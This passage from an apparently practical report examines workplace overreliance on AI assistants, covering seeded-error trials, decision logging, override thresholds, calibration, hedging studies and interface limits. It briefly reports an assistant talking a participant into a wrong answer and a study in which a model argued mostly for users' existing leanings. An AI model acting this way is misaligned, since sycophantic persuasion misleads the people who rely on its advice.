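Even the £17,000 is uncertain, because the safeguard saves money only if staff's acceptance of right advice falls by less than about 9 points. The trial found a fall of 7 points, with a margin of about 6 once the correlation is included, so the true fall could be more than 9. The company has good evidence that the safeguard reduces overreliance, but weak evidence that it saves money. To find out whether it does, the company would need many more participants, or more cases with right advice for each person.

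*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses from relying too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The safeguard helped staff tell good advice from bad, since the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice grew from 25 to 38 points. It also made them reject more advice than they should have, given how accurate the assistant was. A better version would keep the wider gap while losing fewer right answers, perhaps by showing the relevant clause instead of opening the whole contract.

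### What mouse and keyboard logs can show

A test shows how people behave on one day, but some researchers hope to detect overreliance continuously from how people scroll, type and copy. Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, for three tasks with a GPT-4-based assistant that gave false information in each. Participants had 15 minutes per task. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Removing incomplete records left 62 usable logs for the ranking, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

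The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then looked for groups that came mainly from people who had kept many of the assistant's errors, or mainly from people who had kept few.

| Task | Behaviour linked to more overreliance | Behaviour linked to less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copying and pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copying one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
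| Summary, trip | – | Reading the task page at the start |
| Ranking | Switching between assistant and task three or four times in ten seconds | Reading the reply, then ranking the items alone |
| Summary | Scrolling quickly and pasting a long block | Editing particular words and sentences |
| Ranking | Pausing, questioning the assistant, then accepting its answer | – |

Only nine people showed the last pattern, but it is a useful warning. One participant explained their disagreement to the assistant, "and it convinced me". An employer that counted follow-up questions as checking would have rated these people as careful.

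The study's predictive value is low. Of 154 groups of similar behaviour, 54 had overreliance scores that held up reasonably well in data the researchers had set aside. Only 18 of those had scores significantly higher or lower than elsewhere. Each person had one score per task, which the researchers applied to every stretch of that person's activity, so a large group may reflect the habits of a few people. Liu and colleagues call their data "insufficient to develop a predictive model" and did not build a detector, so nobody knows how many careful users one would wrongly flag.

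### Which signals to collect

A deployer can learn more about reliance from a few records of each decision than from mouse movements. The useful records are the assistant's recommendation, the employee's final decision, the reason for any override, and whether the employee opened the source document first. The ICO advises organisations to log when human reviewers challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered. These records exist only if staff enter the decision in software such as an invoice system. If a manager pastes the assistant's advice into a memo, the deployer has to check a sample of memos by hand.

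Such logs are better evidence that an employee skipped a check than that they did one. An employee who accepts advice about a 12-page contract without opening the file probably hasn't read it, but one who opens the file may not have read it either.

Even these signals can mislead. A buyer who knows a supplier's prices by heart may rightly accept the assistant's figure in five seconds, and one who checks it by phoning the supplier leaves no trace in the log. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, difficult tasks and low motivation can produce the same behaviour as overreliance. Staff who learn that opening the contract counts in their favour may open it without reading it. A manager can use the log to decide where to look, but not to establish that a particular person was careless.

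Another objection is that this kind of measurement amounts to surveillance of workers. The objection seems decisive against recording mouse movements and keystrokes, because the intrusion is large and the benefit unproven. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study volunteered and were promised anonymity. An employee whose manager installs the same extension is less free to refuse and has more to lose. People who fear that a basic question will make them look ignorant may stop asking it, or ask it on a personal account the company can't see.

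Recording decisions is easier to defend, because companies already record who approved a payment and because unchecked advice may harm a customer or supplier. The deployer should still limit what it does with the records. It can tell staff what it collects, report results by team and type of decision, and withhold figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten people. It should delete the detailed records after a fixed period and keep them out of performance reviews. Data protection and employment law may require more.

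### When to act

The override rate means little unless the deployer also knows how often the assistant is wrong. In the invoice example, staff override 75 of 1,000 recommendations. If that number falls to 40 while the assistant is still wrong 100 times, staff must be accepting at least 60 wrong recommendations. But if a new model is wrong only 40 times, 40 overrides could mean that staff caught every error. The deployer therefore needs an audit in which someone who did not make the decisions checks a random sample of them, including ones where staff accepted the advice.

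Small counts also fluctuate by chance. A team that settles 250 disputes a quarter would expect about 19 overrides, but the count would usually vary between 11 and 27. A fall from 19 to 15 needs no action, but a fall to 10 is worth investigating.

| Trigger | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall clearly, but the assistant's accuracy doesn't rise | Staff are checking less | Run a seeded-error test |
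| Overrides rise clearly, but accuracy doesn't fall | Staff are rejecting good advice, perhaps after a publicised mistake | Audit the overrides and show staff the results |
| A team accepts 200 recommendations in a row from an assistant that is 90% accurate | About 20 errors have probably got through | Audit those decisions and ask the team how it checks them |
| A year's audits find more than about 39 accepted errors per 1,000 invoice disputes | The assistant costs more than it saves | Add a check or limit the assistant to price disputes |
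| The developer changes the model | Old override figures no longer apply | Set a new baseline after retesting accuracy |

The deployer should calculate override rates separately for each kind of recommendation, because staff may check one kind and accept another without checking. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's profile and responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An average override rate across all candidates could look acceptable even if nobody examined the rejections.

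These thresholds come from arithmetic and invented costs, and no study has tested them in a workplace. A deployer could start with them, record how often crossing each one reveals a real problem, and loosen the ones that mostly raise false alarms.

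## Showing uncertainty so that people act on it

The contract safeguard in the worked trial applied to every answer, so staff opened the file for reliable answers as well as doubtful ones. An assistant that marked its doubtful answers could save much of that effort. This requires estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong, and then presenting the estimate so that people act on it. The purchasing manager won't benefit from even a perfect estimate if she doesn't notice it, and prominent warnings do harm when they appear on the wrong answers.

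*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with 210 people, shows that the value of hedging depends heavily on how well the AI's uncertainty is estimated. Participants judged the moves of an AI that placed puzzle pieces by following another player's instructions, and the researchers measured how differently people acted on right and wrong moves. The difference was 21.5 percentage points in a comparison group that saw no hedges, and 37.3 points when the researchers added hedging phrases to the moves that were actually wrong. It was only 10.0 points when software added the hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. Only 42 people saw that last version, so the figure is rough, but badly placed hedges may well be worse than no hedges.

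### Where an estimate can come from

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The user or the software asks the model how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100 | The number is more generated text and may have little to do with accuracy |
| Internal probabilities | Software reads the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote | Many commercial models don't reveal them, and they partly reflect wording, since "14 days" and "two weeks" compete with each other |
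| Agreement | Software asks the same question several times and compares the answers | It costs more and misses mistakes that the model repeats |
| Separate checker | A second model or a program compares the answer with a source document | It needs the right document, and a second model may make the same mistake |

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal of uncertainty to obtain, because anyone can ask for it in the chat. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared it with internal probabilities in four models that answer without reasoning first. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, stated confidence was higher for the right one 51–68% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, and internal probability was higher for it 62–80% of the time. A useless signal would score 50%. On one set of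 questions, a model stated its confidence as 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Kumaran also let each model later replace its answer with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and the same was true of four reasoning models. If the purchasing manager asks how sure the assistant is and gets "95%", she has mainly learned that it would give the same answer again. Internal probabilities look like the better signal, but Kumaran measured them on single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, and that measurement doesn't directly apply to a paragraph about a penalty clause.

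Stated confidence can also reflect how sure a model generally sounds rather than how likely its answer is to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of one unusual task, the stated confidence of five of six leading models was either unrelated to whether their answers were right or higher when they were wrong. The models did differ reliably in their average confidence. A company that compares two assistants by how sure they sound may therefore not learn which is more accurate.

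### Why asking again misses many errors

A careful user might ask the same question three times in fresh chats and worry only if the answers differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this habit. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

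The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They passed 86% of groups on average, where passing a group meant answering all four of its variants correctly on each of four tries. These results don't give error rates for office work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models had no search or calculation tools.

If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was much higher because the mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking again would not have exposed those errors.

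Asking the same question again to check an answer also works less well as models improve. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 68.7% of single tries and got 83.6% of questions right at least once in four tries, so its answers often changed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% and 97.9% on the same measures. When it was wrong, it almost always repeated the same error, so four matching answers would not have warned the user.

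A second model is a better check, but it makes some of the same mistakes as the first. In groups of four question variants where at least three models failed at least one variant, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average. It would have accounted for 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random variants. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. A checker that reads the signed contract is therefore more useful than one that reads only the first model's answer.

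Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. When staff upload scanned contracts or photographs of charts, the deployer should treat the assistant's answers about them as doubtful, however confident it says it is, and supply the text or underlying figures where possible. Letting the model reason for longer helps mainly with text. At a higher reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate rose by 42 percentage points on the groups covering mathematics and following procedures, but by only 3 points on the vision groups.

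### Whether assistants decline when they should

An assistant can also express doubt by declining to answer. This is the hardest signal to ignore, because it gives the user no answer to copy. It helps only if the assistant declines mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

On current evidence, how often chatbots decline to answer depends far more on the model than on whether the question is answerable. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that declining was the only sensible response. The rate of declining rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and the rise was statistically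 significant for only two models.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Even the best of 11 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose an answer for 17–54% of questions with no correct option, depending on the subject. Both tests used multiple-choice questions, which may push models towards choosing an option. Workplace questions phrased as "A or B?" may have the same effect.

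*AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, which has given developers a reason to train models to guess. The test it introduces penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of current results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate of any large model, at 4%, a difference that a buyer who looks only at accuracy would miss.

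How often a model expresses partial doubt also varies by developer. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges on right answers, so these figures don't show that a hedge from any of these models is a sign of error.

### Measuring calibration

A deployer can measure calibration with past cases that have known answers. It asks the assistant for an answer and a confidence level, groups the answers by stated confidence, and compares each level with the share that were right. Suppose 300 answers give this result:

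| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(200 × 15 + 100 × 5) ÷ 300 ≈ 11.7 points

The 15-point gap is well outside the margin of error, which is about 6 points for 200 answers. The 5-point gap could be chance, since the margin for 100 answers is about 10 points. The deployer should choose how to group the answers before looking at the data, because the grouping also affects the result.

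If an assistant is right only 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence, software can display 75% instead. This makes the stated confidence accurate on average but doesn't change which answers rank as more doubtful. An assistant that states 80% for every answer and is right 80% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide what to check. A second assistant might state 95% for half its answers and 65% for the rest, and be right at those rates. It would be equally accurate and well calibrated, but far more useful because people could check the 65% answers first.

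The two assistants differ in their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first assistant scores 0.16 and the second about 0.14.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, came last with 0.367.

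Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is less useful than the warning about small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small open models stated confidence 60–78 points above their accuracy on a hard test. Training may be partly responsible. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour consistently, cites evidence that calibration can get worse during reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers). A deployer that moves routine questions to a cheaper model should remeasure calibration, even if accuracy barely changes.

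### What a hedge does to the user

In the founding experiment on hedges in chat answers, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer unaided. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

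| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about 9 points. Agreement and accuracy moved in the same directions with impersonal hedges, but those changes could be due to chance. The group without AI was the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

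The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They could still raise accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, which made any reason to doubt it useful. A workplace assistant is right far more often, so it is more important to look at the results for right and wrong answers separately. The table shows how often participants answered correctly in each case.

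| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If these rates held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people in the first-person group would get 87.3% of answers right with no hedges (0.9 × 92.2 + 0.1 × 43.6). Hedging every answer would lower this to 85.5%, and hedging only the wrong ones would raise it to 88.2%. For the impersonal group, the three figures are 88.6%, 79.6% and 90.1%. Hedging everything would therefore make people less accurate with either wording. These are rough estimates, because Kim and colleagues treated this part of their analysis as exploratory and each group had fewer than 100 people.

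First-person hedges had more effect overall, although an impersonal hedge had more effect on the answer that contained it. This seems to be because first-person hedges also made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, participants in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any hedges. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were also more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw "It's not clear" more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. For an assistant that is usually right, an impersonal hedge that names the problem, such as "The two quotations define delivery differently", might preserve more goodwill, but nobody has compared the two wordings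 on such an assistant.

### Marking the doubtful passage

A purchasing manager who reads a hedge at the start of a long reply can't tell whether the doubt concerns the prices or the penalty clause. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely helps. Its 192 participants, who all had degrees but no medical job, answered eight hard medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no estimate of uncertainty, the second saw a bar with one score for the whole reply, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw each word shaded a deeper red the lower the probability the model had given it.

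| | No estimate | Whole reply | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link in the reply | 55.7% | No significant drop | **31.8%** | No significant drop |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant drop | **24.7%** | No significant drop |

Figures in bold differ significantly from the group with no estimate. No form of marking made people more accurate, and two made them behave less cautiously.

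Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI by about 6 points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants may have assumed that unshaded text had been confirmed. The shading was also a poor guide to truth, since a model can assign high confidence to a false date.

The diagram of steps led people to check less, as logs of their clicks and searches confirmed. People can evidently use a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for verification. One participant explained that the tool already seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, they judged it no better than people who didn't have the diagram.

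The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different design. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, and better estimates might have helped more. Still, the results count against the assumption that more information about uncertainty makes people more careful.

### Numbers and labels

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. Some read "85%" as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the reply that was accurate or as how closely the reply followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between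 meanings during the interview.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, physics or medicine. Some replies carried a high- or low-confidence label or percentage, some carried sources, and some had no indicator. The effects were small. People rated the accuracy of replies marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so even the low-confidence replies were rated above the midpoint on average. Percentages led to less trust than plain labels. The only percentages tested were 85% and 30%, so the study doesn't show how people would react to 99%.

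Participants who learned that a reply was wrong lost more trust in the chatbot if the reply had been marked as high-confidence. Deployers therefore have a reason to understate confidence when they can't measure it. However, participants only gave their opinions of a screenshot and didn't have to act on the reply. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, the most common way to check an answer was to look it up online, and one of the least common was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. An indicator that points to the relevant page of a document would build on people's habit of looking answers up.

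### When a check pays for itself

Even an honest percentage leaves the user to decide how much doubt is too much. The deployer can work this out from two costs. Suppose a check costs £40 of staff time and always catches an error, and an accepted error costs £4,000, as in the invoice example. Checking pays when

chance of error × £4,000 > £40

which is whenever the chance of error is above 1%. An answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected loss of £200, five times the cost of the check. Most people would call 95% high confidence, so a "low confidence" flag would never appear on it.

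The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

| Cost of an accepted error | Check when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| £100 | 40% |
| £400 | 10% |
| £4,000 | 1% |
| £40,000 | 0.1% |

If a check catches only half the errors, each threshold doubles.

A flag can be informative and still miss too many errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 100 of 1,000 disputes and flags 150 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A flagged answer is then wrong 33% of the time and an unflagged one 5.9% of the time, which is better discrimination than many of the models above achieve. If staff check only the flagged answers, the checks cost £6,000. The other 50 errors are unflagged, and if staff accept 70% of them, as before, the accepted errors cost £140,000. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost £40,000.

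When an error costs £400, the same flag works well. The error rate is far above the 10% threshold for flagged answers and below it for unflagged ones, so staff can check only the flagged answers. Flags therefore suit decisions with moderate stakes. Where an error costs thousands of pounds, staff should check every answer and use the flag only to decide which to check first or most thoroughly.

For a £4,000 decision, a deployer could in principle exempt the assistant's most confident answers from checks, but only with good evidence that fewer than 1% of them are wrong. Getting that evidence takes about 300 test answers of the same kind with no errors.

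The software can apply a threshold to the confidence score so that employees don't have to judge whether the score is high enough. A message such as "Read clause 9 before you refuse this charge" is easier to act on than "Confidence: 94%", and employees can't mistake it for a sign that someone has already checked.

### How warnings fail

Most assistants display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice applies to every answer, at best it makes people warier of right and wrong answers alike, as the stern warning in the first section did. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers despite such notices. (A trial in the next section compares disclaimers with highlighting.) Instructing the assistant to hedge every reply has the same problem, and staff will probably learn to skip the hedge.

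Warnings can also disappear between the chat and the decision. Suppose the assistant tells the purchasing manager that supplier B's late-delivery payments "appear to be capped at 5%, although the schedule that sets the cap is missing from the file". She asks for a summary, which gives the cap as 5% without the warning, and pastes it into her memo. The director who reads the memo doesn't learn that the schedule is missing. Coloured shading and confidence bars are lost even more easily, because they are part of the screen display and usually vanish when someone copies the text.

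Kim, Villavicencio, Warren and their colleagues all stopped measuring once participants had answered a question or rated a reply, so their studies don't show how often a chatbot's warnings are kept when its claims go into a memo. A deployer could estimate this by taking 50 memos, finding the hedged claims in the chats behind them and counting how many are still hedged in the memos.

A doubt is more likely to be passed on if it is written as a check still to be done than as a word like "probably". The company can use the system prompt to instruct the assistant to end each reply and summary with a list headed "Not confirmed" that names the document to check. The memo template can also have a column for the source that the author read. If the manager pastes the 5% figure without opening the schedule, the director sees an empty cell beside it.

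The deployer should test any such warning with the seeded-error method before relying on it. The wrong answers in the test must carry only the warnings that the assistant really produces for them. If the tester adds a warning to every planted error, the test will overstate how well the warnings work, as the puzzle experiment did when the researchers placed the hedges themselves.

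## Limiting reliance through the interface and the workflow

The purchasing manager can ignore a warning, but a limit changes what she can do, through the software or a company procedure. There are four kinds of limits.

| Limit on | Example | Intended effect | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | She enters her own choice of supplier before she sees the assistant's | She has a view of her own to compare with the advice | She enters a random guess, or asks another chatbot first |
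| Content | The assistant sets out the evidence on both suppliers but recommends neither | She has to weigh the evidence herself | She asks "Which would you pick?" |
| Extent | The chat ends after six messages, or she has to start a fresh one | Early mistakes don't carry over, and she gets a moment to reconsider | She opens another chat and pastes in the old one |
| Access | The company switches the assistant off for dismissals, or for teams that accept too many planted errors | The decision never depends on the assistant's advice | She uses a personal account, or describes the case as hypothetical |

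### Where the approach comes from

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice through "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they see or accept an answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

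Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The results of these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
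| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut the share of participants who followed wrong advice by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, participants with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so forcing probably prevented some good decisions too. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

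The benefit was smaller on the full decision, which included choosing the replacement. There, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased fully correct decisions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing doesn't work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

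### Answering first

An answer-first rule requires a manager to record her own answer before she consults the chatbot. She can then compare her answer with the chatbot's advice, and her employer has a record of what she first thought. The rule doesn't protect her from a persuasive conversation. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered first, and most of those who disagreed with GPT-5 still switched to its answer.

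The rule also takes time to work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read documents and write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a GPT-4o chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all. The table gives the average essay scores, which depend mainly on the number of valid arguments.

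| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, the late group did better, but no two groups' scores differed significantly. People with 30 minutes and late access did, however, write less one-sided essays than those who never had the chatbot. In their own tests, the researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle wrong answers. It does suggest that a manager whose memo is due in ten minutes may do worse if she has to start without the chatbot.

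She should also record her first answer outside the chat, for example in the memo template. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which a language model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. If she tells the assistant "I'd choose B", it may therefore repeat her view with more reasons for it.

Delaying the assistant's reply is easier to set up but looks less promising in a chat. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a GPT-4o assistant that began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the wait did not significantly affect how often people wrote new prompts or copied text. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did, although the same model wrote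 them all.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five described using the time, for example to reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so their results don't contradict those from the 30-second wait in the meal experiment. But they raise the possibility that a pause makes a wrong answer more convincing.

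### Withholding the recommendation

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a randomised trial of three changes to an assistant's advice. The 400 participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then read a fixed piece of GPT-4o advice and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was good or bad.

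One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth got an "implicit answer", which argued for an LSAT option without naming it or left out the last step of the jar calculation.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as reliance. Figures in bold differ significantly from those for unchanged advice.

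| | LSAT: followed bad advice | LSAT: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | **38%** | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Implicit answer | **37%** | 42% | **57%** | **33%** |

The implicit answer reduced overreliance on both tasks, but on the jars it also more than tripled underreliance. People had to finish the sum to learn what the assistant recommended, and some evidently didn't think it was worth the effort. If a workplace assistant is right in 90 of every 100 cases where it disagrees with the user, then at the rates for the jars, withholding the final figure would stop people from following bad advice in about 3 of those cases and cause them to ignore good advice in about 22 more.

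On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced overreliance but may also have led people to reject more good advice. On the jars, it had little effect unless the researchers counted advice as adopted only when people followed it almost exactly. By that standard, highlighting cut the share who adopted good advice from 47% to 30%. Participants who saw it also rated the advice less accurate and helpful.

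The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions, where both kinds of error fell. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own, but the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was barely significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence for a permanent notice, because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons and the improvement did not appear in the jar task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

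The trial can't show whether answering first helps, because every group answered first. It also didn't test a neutral comparison of the options, since the implicit answer still gave arguments for one of them. A table of both suppliers' terms, with no recommendation, might work better or worse.

### Questions and counter-arguments

Another way to withhold a recommendation is to have the assistant ask questions. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested this and five other obstacles with 24 people, who wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each version of the chatbot. Participants remembered much more of what they had written with the version that only asked questions than with an ordinary chatbot. They also took nearly twice as long, about six minutes instead of three. One participant, who had already decided what to argue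 and wanted supporting information, found the questions frustrating.

The assistant can also give its answer and then ask the user questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

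People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if questions. The difference between them and people who got no questions was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that asking questions is better than asking none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted the most faulty plans. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims.

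Counter-arguments can change people's minds without improving their decisions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment on a moral dilemma after reading a model's counter-argument. Such dilemmas have no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether the reversals were improvements. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in group decisions. The devil's advocate had a subtle effect on the outcome, and one junior member thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without it. Another junior member said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

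A deployer that wants counter-arguments should have the assistant argue against its own recommendation, for example by giving the best case for supplier A after it has recommended supplier B. An assistant that argues against the user's own answer can talk her out of a correct one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An assistant can also answer without giving reasons, which might make it less persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations and sources in the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer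 as Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

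The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. Theta was right half the time, and people were most accurate with sources alone, at about 53%. If the same rates applied to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 63% of the time with only the answer, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. A deployer with an accurate assistant should therefore keep the explanations and add sources.

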